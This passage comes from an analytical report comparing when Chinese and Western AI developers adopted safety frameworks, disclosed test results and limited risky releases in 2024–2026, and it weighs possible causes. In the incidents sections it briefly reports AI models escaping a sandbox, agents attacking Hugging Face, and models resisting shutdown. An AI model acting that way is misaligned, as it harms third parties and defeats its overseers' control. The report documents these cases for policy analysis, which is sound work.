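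| xAI | May 2024 | August 2025 | February 2025 (draft) | None known |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None known | None by June 2026 | None known |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | August 2026 (cyber only) | None by June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | July 2025 (other developers' models) | July 2025 (advice to developers) | None known |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | September 2025 (general safety) | December 2026 | None known |
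| Moonshot | Unclear | October 2026 (cyber only) | None known | October 2026 |
| Tencent | December 2024 | November 2026 (brief conclusions) | None known | November 2026 |
| Alibaba | December 2024 | November 2026 (brief conclusions) | None known | November 2026 |

The companies made their safety pledges fairly close together in time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Zhipu signed a pledge in Seoul ten months later, on the same day as xAI and the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge seven months after that. The gaps are much wider for test results and frameworks.

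OpenAI, like Zhipu, changed a release before it had a framework. In 2019 it published its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It published its framework almost five years later. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022 and used it for safety research.

The last column is the hardest to compare. Most Chinese developers plan to offer their models' weights for download, so they have a release they could cancel. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely do, because they normally keep the weights of their main models private.

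The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June that year, states that Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework. The institute had earlier listed Zhipu as having one, but the newer finding is very probably correct, partly because Zhipu answered the institute's survey and could have pointed to a document. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that a separate tracker of the Seoul commitments found that Zhipu had given no evidence of fulfilling any of their five main areas by the February 2025 deadline.

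Part of the Western companies' lead consists of commitments they no longer fully hold to. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

### Calendar dates and company age

The next table shows the three measures of the delay for the four developers with the clearest dates. Age is the time from the company's founding to its first framework.

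| Developer | First framework | Founded | Age at that point | First model at GPT-4's level or above | Delay after that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Early 2021 | About 2.6 years | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 5.4 months early |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | December 2015 | 8.0 years | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 9.2 months |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | DeepMind, 2010 | More than 13 years | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 | 3 days |
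| DeepSeek | 3 December 2026 | July 2023 | 3.4 years | V3, 26 December 2024 | 23.2 months |

By calendar date DeepSeek is last. It published about 38 months after Anthropic, 36 after OpenAI and 31 after Google DeepMind.

DeepSeek moves up to second when the companies are ranked by their age at publication, youngest first. OpenAI was more than twice as old as DeepSeek when it published, and DeepMind was about four times as old. Meta, founded in 2004, was about 21 years old.

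However, age is a poor guide to how long a company neglected severe risks. DeepMind spent most of its first decade on systems that played games or predicted the shapes of proteins, and had no chatbot to test for dangerous advice. The founding date is also somewhat arbitrary. Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups in April 2023, and if we count from the merger, the company was 13 months old when it published its framework.

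Later companies also had examples to copy, while Anthropic had to write the first safety policy without one. By August 2024, when DeepSeek was 13 months old, METR was already comparing several published policies, and DeepSeek could have adapted one of them.

The fairest comparison by age is with xAI, which Elon Musk founded in the same year as DeepSeek. xAI published a draft framework when it was a little under two years old, about 22 months before DeepSeek published its own. Despite publishing earlier, xAI was not a careful company. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies a failing grade in 2026 and found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

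### Delay since reaching GPT-4's level

Another method is to count from the date when a developer first had a model as capable as GPT-4, which was the best in the world in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

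GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 126.19 in a later one. The scores differ because, as Epoch AI explains, it calculates all models' scores together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition. For example, the first version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 125.98 in the later edition, which is higher than GPT-4's earlier score but lower than its later one.

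In the later edition, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 127.17, both just above GPT-4. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.12. Anthropic therefore published its framework before it had a model at GPT-4's level. Google DeepMind published its own within days of reaching that level, while DeepSeek took almost two years.

These figures depend on some debatable choices:

- **OpenAI:** the table counts GPT-4 itself. If OpenAI had to beat GPT-4, its first qualifying model would be GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, and its framework would be almost four months early.
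- **Google DeepMind:** Epoch's lists have no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in February 2024 and presented as a rival to GPT-4. Counting from that model would make the delay about three months.
- **DeepSeek:** V2, from May 2024, scored 125.49 in the earlier edition, just 0.31 points below GPT-4. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so V2 may have been as good. Counting from V2 would increase DeepSeek's delay to 31 months.

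DeepSeek published a framework later than others because it reached GPT-4's level later and then took longer to write one. The table uses the same dates to show how many days of the delay came from each.

| Compared with | DeepSeek's total delay | Reached GPT-4's level later by | Took longer after that by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,081 days | 653 days | 428 days |
| Google DeepMind | 930 days | 226 days | 704 days |
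| Anthropic | 1,171 days | 301 days | 870 days |

DeepSeek's later start explains 60% of its delay behind OpenAI in adopting a framework, but only about a quarter of its delay behind Google DeepMind or Anthropic. DeepSeek was therefore slow to adopt one even allowing for when it started.

GPT-4's level is a low threshold, though. Few people now think GPT-4 was capable enough to cause severe harm, so a developer could reasonably have waited for a stronger model before writing detailed rules. If we count from GPT-5's score of 150 instead, the first DeepSeek model in Epoch's list to reach it is V4 Flash 0731, which scored 154.35 and came out on 31 July 2026. DeepSeek published its policy four months later.

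DeepSeek is still behind the American companies by this more generous measure, since they had frameworks before any of their models reached 150. When Anthropic published its framework, its highest-scoring model was at about 121.

Alibaba has waited longer than DeepSeek did. Its Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4 in September 2024, and more than 26 months later the company had no known safety framework. Mistral passed GPT-4 in July 2024 and still had none in June 2026, so Chinese companies are not the only ones with long delays.

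Epoch's index is less useful for the other Chinese organisations. Its first scores above GPT-4 for Moonshot and Zhipu are from July and September 2025, but both companies had earlier models that Epoch did not score, including a Moonshot model that competed with OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM-20B scored only 111.67 in 2023, and the laboratory appears to have published its framework before Epoch had scored any of its models above GPT-4.

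### The SemiAnalysis count

A company can publish a framework without publishing the tests behind it. In October 2026, Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's count of published test results, which covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

| Evidence for the release | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
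| Safety result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result published later | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and counted a result if it gave a number or a substantial conclusion about a named model. The result could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

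General statements did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and is developing internal systems to manage risk, but a reader can't connect any of this to a particular model.

The definition is also generous because it counts a test for rude language as much as one for help with biological weapons. So at most 31 releases have published results on severe risks, and probably far fewer do.

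The press reports do not explain the remaining 13 releases. Their developers may have made general safety claims without giving results, or published results that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to one version of a model. Even if all 13 had proper results, the share would rise only to 5.1%.

The way SemiAnalysis counted variants has a larger effect, because it did not apply a main model's result to other sizes in the same family. Epoch lists six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, all released on 18 September 2024, with scores from 87 for the smallest to 119 for the largest. If Alibaba had tested only the largest, it would have had a published result for only one of the six releases, or 17%, under this method. Yet the smallest model was far weaker than GPT-4, so we would have learned very little from testing its ability to plan a cyberattack.

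A company that releases many small models will therefore look worse than one that releases a single large model, even if both test their best model equally well. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies.

Including research models also lowers the percentage, but only slightly. SemiAnalysis counted 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research. If all 31 published results belonged to product models, the share for products would be 4.2%.

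The starting date also matters, because companies were not expected to publish such results in 2021. Counting only the largest models released since the Seoul summit would better show how companies behave now. Concordia AI found that five of ten major developers had recently published an evaluation alongside a model, which suggests that such a count would give a higher figure.

The count also ended before Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba released their models with reduced hacking ability.

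SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. Their share would probably be higher, but finding out by how much would require counting their small models and minor updates in the same way. Google, Meta and Microsoft also release families of small open models, which would lower the American percentage.

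The nine releases with results at launch are perhaps the most important figure for open models, because people may already have downloaded a model by the time later results appear. In Transformer, Hashim gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually removed from its official page, but copies still circulate widely.

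### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies from 0 to 4.3 on a much wider range of safety practices. It published one edition of its index in December 2025, using evidence up to 8 November, and the next in July 2026.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
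| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The top three companies were well ahead of the Chinese ones, but Zhipu and Alibaba did better than xAI and Mistral. The three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had likewise concluded that safety lagged behind ambition across the industry, and that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

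To produce the grades, the institute's staff collect public documents, outside test results and survey answers, and arrange them under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas to get the overall score.

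The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so another panel could reach different grades from the same evidence. Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points in 2026, and Zhipu was only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. The institute also added two indicators that year, on safety incidents and military use, so that edition isn't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

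Some indicators measure agreement with the institute as much as safety. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

The institute credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers, building some safety research into its products and making some preparation for responding to incidents. It praised Alibaba for doing better than expected on safety benchmarks and for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba's Qwen team and security team also did separate safety work. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral received no such praise.

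Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, the area that includes ordinary safety benchmarks. Each got a C-, while Meta got a D-. Both Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests. This pattern fits the Chinese rules' emphasis on content.

The panel also gave both companies a D- for safety frameworks, even though neither had published one. The Future of Life Institute said their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It recommended that they do more of their own safety research, and described leaving severe risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

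The 2026 grades are already out of date for the Chinese companies. They rely on evidence from before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, three of its rivals reduced their models' hacking ability, and DeepSeek published its policy. An edition that includes these events should improve DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks, if DeepSeek is still in the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute selected companies for the 2026 edition, but the institute kept it in for that edition only. DeepSeek has since released V4.

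### What the count and the grades leave out

Both measures depend mainly on what companies choose to make public. Companies therefore get little credit for anonymous results, such as the CAICT ratings that ChinAI describes, or for tests they did not share, like those DeepSeek reportedly ran in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. It also can't check what companies report about themselves or assess how well they protect their model weights from theft. Theft matters less for companies that publish their weights, but it could become important if DeepSeek starts keeping its best models private.

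The index also omits ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are among the most relevant organisations. Its grades therefore could not reflect the new safety department at ByteDance that Concordia AI reported in October 2026.

Neither measure easily captures plans or spending. In his July 2026 memo to Zhipu's staff, Tang Jie also said the company would commit resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), to research on how models work internally. Inferential Gap considers this one of the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer, but suggests checking whether Zhipu hires many people for the work. The money would not add to SemiAnalysis's count until Zhipu published results for a named model.

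## What explains the timing

Five leading Chinese companies took their first steps to limit releases because of severe risks within 16 weeks of one another. Zhipu announced the delay of GLM-5.3's weights on 14 August 2026. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba reduced their new models' hacking ability in October and November, and DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December. Factors that stayed the same throughout might explain the long wait, but a good explanation also has to include something that changed, to account for why the companies then acted so close together.

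### How the cases compare

All five companies had to work on content safety before they could launch a chatbot in China, and none is known to have limited a release because of severe risks before August 2026. Four of them began with cyberattacks. None gave up open weights altogether. They differed in what they did first and in what they had to lose:

| Organisation | First clear action on severe risks | What set it apart |
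|---|---|---|
| Scientists and advisers | Detailed warnings in 2021 | No products to delay |
| Government | Guidance on loss of control in 2024 | Wanted AI to drive economic growth |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Framework and tests in July 2025 | State support and few customers to lose |
| Zhipu | Pledge in May 2024 | Close links to Tsinghua's scientists |
| DeepSeek | Pledge in December 2024 | A reputation built on open models |
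| Moonshot | Reduced hacking ability in October 2026 | Two public safety failures that summer |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Pledge in December 2024 | Large businesses outside AI |

The organisations with the least to lose commercially generally turned to safety first. This pattern does not hold among the companies, because Zhipu, a start-up with little revenue, acted before Alibaba and Tencent.

Some of the conditions around the companies changed in 2026 and others hardly did:

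| Condition | Before 2026 | During 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in cyber skills between the best open and closed models | Six to ten months | Four to seven months by June |
| Binding Chinese rules | Mostly about content | Still mostly about content |
| Official signals | Guidance and general statements | Xi Jinping's speech, stronger guidance and draft export limits |
| Access to advanced chips | Restricted | Still restricted |
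| Open weights as a way to win users | Very important | Still very important |
| European AI law | Duties from August 2025 without enforcement | Enforcement from 2 August |
| Public incidents involving AI agents | Few | Several from July onwards |
| Chinese organisations able to test for severe risks | Few | More |

### Severe risks as the leaders' problem

A company that trails the frontier may assume that the leaders will meet any severe danger first, and that it can copy their precautions once its own models catch up. It would then take precautions as it neared the frontier, starting in the area where it was closest.

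The cyber results fit this explanation well. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were well behind the best American models at building attacks, and their developers published the weights without restricting the models' cyber ability. But Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% scored by Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

The companies' own statements support this explanation. In spring 2026, Moonshot's technicians said they didn't need to study the dangers of superintelligence because they had too little computing power. By December, DeepSeek was citing the rapid rise in capability as the background to its policy. In the policy's opening, which the Chinese technology site TMTPost quotes, DeepSeek adds that frontier models may already have shown the potential to cause systemic harm.

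Closeness to the frontier does not reliably predict when a company will act. In November, Concordia AI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 below the best open and closed models in every area it tested. DeepSeek therefore had less reason to hurry than its rivals, yet it wrote the most complete rules. It may have been preparing for stronger models.

A comparison from 2025 also suggests that capability isn't the whole explanation. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss that July for more safety tests. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that this did not make it substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. They may have tested privately, but capability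 and openness can't explain why only OpenAI published its results. OpenAI already had a safety framework and staff who ran such tests, which most Chinese companies seem to have lacked.

### Scarce chips, staff and money

Safety testing takes up chips and engineers' time that a company could otherwise use to train models or serve paying customers. A company short of chips and engineers may devote all of them to catching up in capability.

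Chinese developers make this argument themselves. Around July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, that American chip export limits left laboratories with fewer resources for testing and made them more likely to cut corners (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). They said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Engineers also lose time adapting models to run on Huawei's chips.

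People who blame the chip shortage want Washington to lift its limits, so they have a reason to exaggerate. If scarcity were decisive, the richest companies would have acted first, but Zhipu, which had little revenue, acted about three months before Alibaba and Tencent. Scarce chips are also a poor explanation for not writing a framework, which takes staff time but almost no computing power.

Moonshot's behaviour suggests that its priorities changed more than its resources did. By October it had found enough computing power to train a second version of K3.1 Pro without the data filtering and measure the difference. The comparison's cost is not public, but its only obvious purpose was to show how well the safeguard worked.

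Resources improved somewhat in 2026. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, expected Chinese developers to gain more access to advanced Nvidia hardware outside China and more domestic chips by the end of the year. Zhipu had also raised money. But Huawei's largest new system was not due until the fourth quarter, too late to help with GLM-5.3. Scarcity therefore probably reduced how much testing companies did but did not determine when they started.

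### Rules that reward content safety

A Chinese company must pass content tests before launching a public chatbot, but no regulator appears to require a test for biological or cyber risks. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to hire people for the compulsory tests. If this explanation is right, all the companies should be fairly good at content safety and weak on severe risks.

The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba their best grades for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a duty to comply with rules, and already found the existing ones burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

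Petar Tsankov, head of the compliance company LatticeFlow AI, made a similar criticism earlier, in February 2025, when he said that DeepSeek had "focused mainly on capabilities and toxicity". Capacity, a trade magazine, reported that his company had tested two smaller versions of R1, not the full model. This is modest support, both because of that limit and because Tsankov's business depends on finding such faults.

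According to Actualno, the rules also applied mainly to online services inside China, while companies treated the open models they published on foreign platforms as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals. A chatbot on a Chinese website therefore faced more official checks than a downloadable model, which nobody could withdraw once it was released.

The binding rules still dealt mostly with content in late 2026, so they explain the long neglect of severe risks better than they explain the change. A new government rule in April may have mattered, because it required companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, and DeepSeek's policy depends on a new ethics committee. The rule could explain why that committee exists, but it does not require risk tiers or conditions for publishing weights. It also applied to Alibaba and Tencent, which are not known to have written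 similar policies.

### Waiting for signals from Beijing

Chinese companies may keep quiet about a risk they know of until officials show that they take it seriously. Publishing a safety standard too early could look presumptuous, and admitting that a model is dangerous could attract unwelcome attention.

In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao connect Beijing's caution to companies' habit of keeping information about AI risks confidential. The unpublished tests that DeepSeek reportedly ran in 2025 would fit this habit. Chang and Hsiao write that the tests concerned risks to public safety and social stability, but details of their scope and timing are not available.

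The companies' announcements came fairly soon after official signals. Four weeks after Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should remain under human control, Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thought it showed that China's safety researchers should now be taken seriously. The other four companies acted within 12 weeks of TC260's September framework, which described models that had resisted being shut down.

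Earlier government signals about safety had been weaker. For example, the government supported Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to companies' models before release or that its findings affected official approval, so companies could ignore it without penalty.

The draft export rules of 16 October offer a more specific explanation for the focus on hacking. Because the ban would cover tools that can attack critical infrastructure, a company that removed offensive skills from its model would have a better chance of keeping it available abroad. Moonshot announced its changes only eight days later, but companies may have had months of warning. Graylin cites reports from July that officials were considering tighter export limits and had already talked with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to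 the best models.

However, laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that they had felt no pressure to close their models. He suggested that they had not yet heard about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, read the October draft as showing that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models, not that it had decided to.

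The signals also conflicted. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the same collection as Graylin, argues that Xi's speech made openness the centre of China's AI strategy. Filtering the training data suited a company aware of both signals, because it could reduce an obvious risk and still publish the weights. This explanation fits Zhipu's delay less well, because the delay came two months before the draft and the company attributed it to its model's cyber ability.

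### The commercial value of open weights

Free downloads help Chinese companies win developers, who may later pay for a faster hosted service. A company that withholds its best model risks losing those developers to a rival. Companies that depend most on open models are therefore likely to be the slowest to accept limits, and to prefer limits that still allow a release.

Foreign users make this more important. Graylin reports that ordinary text services earn little in China, so companies look to foreign customers for growth. He concludes that commercial interests did more than politics to keep Chinese models open. Openness is also a large part of DeepSeek's reputation. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that the company's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release.

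This explains the form of the companies' precautions very well. Zhipu's delay lasted two weeks, and data filtering required no delay. DeepSeek wrote conditions under which it might withhold weights but did not apply them to a particular model. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private, but by 4 December it had released a smaller Qwen4 model for download, according to TechNode.

DeepSeek gives other reasons for staying open, Yicai Global reports, arguing that open weights help academic research and economic innovation, improve transparency and strengthen society's defences. These benefits are real, and they also support its business.

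The order in which the companies acted supports this explanation less well. DeepSeek, which depends on open models, was the last of the five to act, as expected, but Zhipu depends on them too and was the first. The cost of limiting a release also cannot explain why companies published so few test results. A company can publish a poor result and still release the model, although the result might put some customers off.

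Open weights were at least as valuable to these companies in 2026 as in 2025. That value can explain why the companies chose mild measures, but some other pressure must have led them to adopt any measures at all.

### European law and foreign customers

European law is the most specific foreign pressure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test for those risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Arab48 explains that an open licence doesn't exempt such a model.

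For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. The Commission can also impose fines. Later that month it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies. Some were Chinese, but the Commission did not name them. If this pressure drove the timing, Chinese companies with European users should have started publishing documents on the main risks the law covers in the following months.

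DeepSeek's policy looks a lot like such a document. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes available, singles out four systemic risks:

| Code of Practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical and biological risks |
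| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |

The wording of DeepSeek's policy also resembles that of the AI Act. The policy covers systemic risks from models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家. The AI Act connects systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", though its definition doesn't include "dual-use".

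Some of the procedures also match the Code, whose text Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deciding whether to go ahead, write a safety report on each model, and publish summaries of their framework and reports where necessary. DeepSeek published a summary of its internal policy and promised a model card with each release. The Code also exempts a model from its commitment to protect models against theft if a more capable model can already be downloaded. DeepSeek makes much the same comparison for its lowest tier, but uses it to decide how closely to check a model before release.

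These similarities make European influence on the policy's wording quite likely, but they don't show that it led DeepSeek to write a policy. The accounts by TechNode, Yicai Global and IT之家 don't mention any reference to European law, so whether the policy cites it is unconfirmed. DeepSeek could also have taken the four categories from a Chinese source. Concordia AI's "systemic risk" assessment of V4 Pro 0813, published about a week earlier, covered all four, though Concordia AI may itself have borrowed them from the Code.

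DeepSeek's releases that summer suggest that it was not urgently worried about European fines. It published the weights of V4 Pro 0813 eleven days after enforcement began, without a full set of severe-risk results, and released V4.1 Flash in September. The Commission's questions in late August could plausibly have led DeepSeek to commission an assessment and write the policy, which came out just over three months later. But nobody has publicly confirmed that DeepSeek received the questions.

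It is also unclear which DeepSeek models the strictest duties cover. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. But the Commission can also designate other models with equivalent impact or capabilities, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. A company therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties by training efficiently.

European law seems to have been insufficient by itself, and it explains DeepSeek's document better than it explains the wider change. Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent had no known safety framework covering the four risks by early December, and their precautions focused mainly on hacking. The French company Mistral had signed the Code but had not published a framework by June 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce the law at that point.

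Other foreign demands gave DeepSeek little reason to write about severe risks. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order relied on a 2018 law on government supplier security, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). Three South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek in February 2025 over data concerns. A promise to test for biological risks would not have addressed either complaint.

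Regulators had also done little to stop DeepSeek's growth outside the West. *DeepSeek One Year Later* cites market share estimates of 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Foreign business customers might still have asked for safety documents, especially as Chinese companies earned more of their revenue abroad, but the companies' reported announcements do not mention such requests.

### Incidents

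A serious incident can force managers to deal with a risk they had put off. The company whose model was involved is then likely to act first, and in the area where the failure occurred.

Moonshot partly fits this pattern. It reduced its next model's hacking ability after K3 escaped its sandbox, but announced nothing similar for biological weapons after Mindgard's test. Zhipu acted on its own test results, without any public failure of GLM-5.3.

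DeepSeek had faced bad publicity for much longer. In February 2025, Capacity reported that R1 had failed to block any harmful prompts in tests by researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. DeepSeek published its release policy 22 months later. In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported real attacks using a DeepSeek model. This was a more serious warning and came much closer to the policy's publication, but DeepSeek is not known to have given it as a reason.

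The dates alone can't show that incidents caused these decisions. From July to October 2026, a new problem involving AI models became public roughly once a month. Almost any announcement that autumn would therefore have followed an incident by a few weeks, even if the company had planned it long before.

Incidents at American companies may have affected Chinese developers partly through Chinese regulators. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a senior Chinese official warned about similar behaviour.

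### Founders, funders and suspicion of safety talk

Anthropic put safety research ahead of a release as early as 2022, and American companies worked alongside independent safety nonprofits that had no real equivalent in China. Companies near such groups are more likely to hire safety researchers and to be criticized for neglecting safety. One would therefore expect Chinese companies to have started late, and those closest to scientists worried about AI safety to have started first.

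Zhipu fits this explanation well. It had the closest known links to the worried scientists, and it was the first Chinese company to make a severe-risk pledge and to delay a release. DeepSeek calls itself "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI" in a public document about its models. Pursuing AGI does not by itself explain a lack of interest in severe risks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursued it too.

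How developers define AGI may matter more. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories saw it as AI "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Engineers who think of AGI as a very useful worker have less reason to worry about losing control of it than those who imagine a machine far more intelligent than people.

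The community around the founders changed in 2026, though the founders themselves did not. Safety papers had become much more common, and a company could now commission a broad assessment from Concordia AI in Beijing. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference, with several institutions now sharing testing and research. Graylin was more doubtful and expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. TC260's September framework supports Triolo's view of officials, but it is weaker evidence about companies.

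Some Chinese readers also suspect that American safety warnings are meant to hold China back, and Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* reports that Beijing has accused Anthropic of this. The suspicion has some basis. When DeepSeek published no safety tests for V3.2, Hashim argued in Transformer that its apparent negligence strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. A Chinese manager could conclude that poor test results would be used against the company, although publishing no results led to the same argument.

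Four of the five Chinese companies acted in the autumn of 2026, when state media were attacking American calls for a slowdown. If suspicion had controlled the timing, they would have been least likely to act then. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Yicai's Chinese edition. DeepSeek must have started writing the policy earlier, but it didn't delay publication to avoid appearing to follow the Americans. Suspicion may have affected how the companies defended open models more than when they acted.

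### Explanations the evidence cannot separate

Mistral had no known severe-risk results or published framework by mid-2026, even though it faced neither China's content rules nor American restrictions on chip exports to China. A company can therefore be late without those conditions. Like the Chinese companies, Mistral was behind the frontier, published open models, and was not founded around safety. One company is not enough evidence to tell which of these features mattered most, and Mistral may have been late for different reasons.

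The change in 2026 is even harder to attribute to one cause. More capable models caused more serious incidents, and both gave officials new reasons to warn about loss of control. Government policy was already responding to capability. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that R1's success gave China's leaders new confidence, and that they then promised to create and improve AI laws. Capability may therefore have influenced companies both directly and through the government.

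Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy to this combination of more capable agents and TC260's framework. DeepSeek gives something close to the first cause as background, but the article offers no direct evidence that the framework influenced the policy. European enforcement and the draft export rules arrived in the same few months, so they fit the timing too.

Later behaviour could help separate these causes. If Beijing dropped the export proposal and Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba then put the attack data back into training, fear of export limits would look like their main reason for removing it. If European law mattered most, more Chinese companies should publish frameworks covering all four of the Code's risks, including companies that have so far dealt mainly with hacking.
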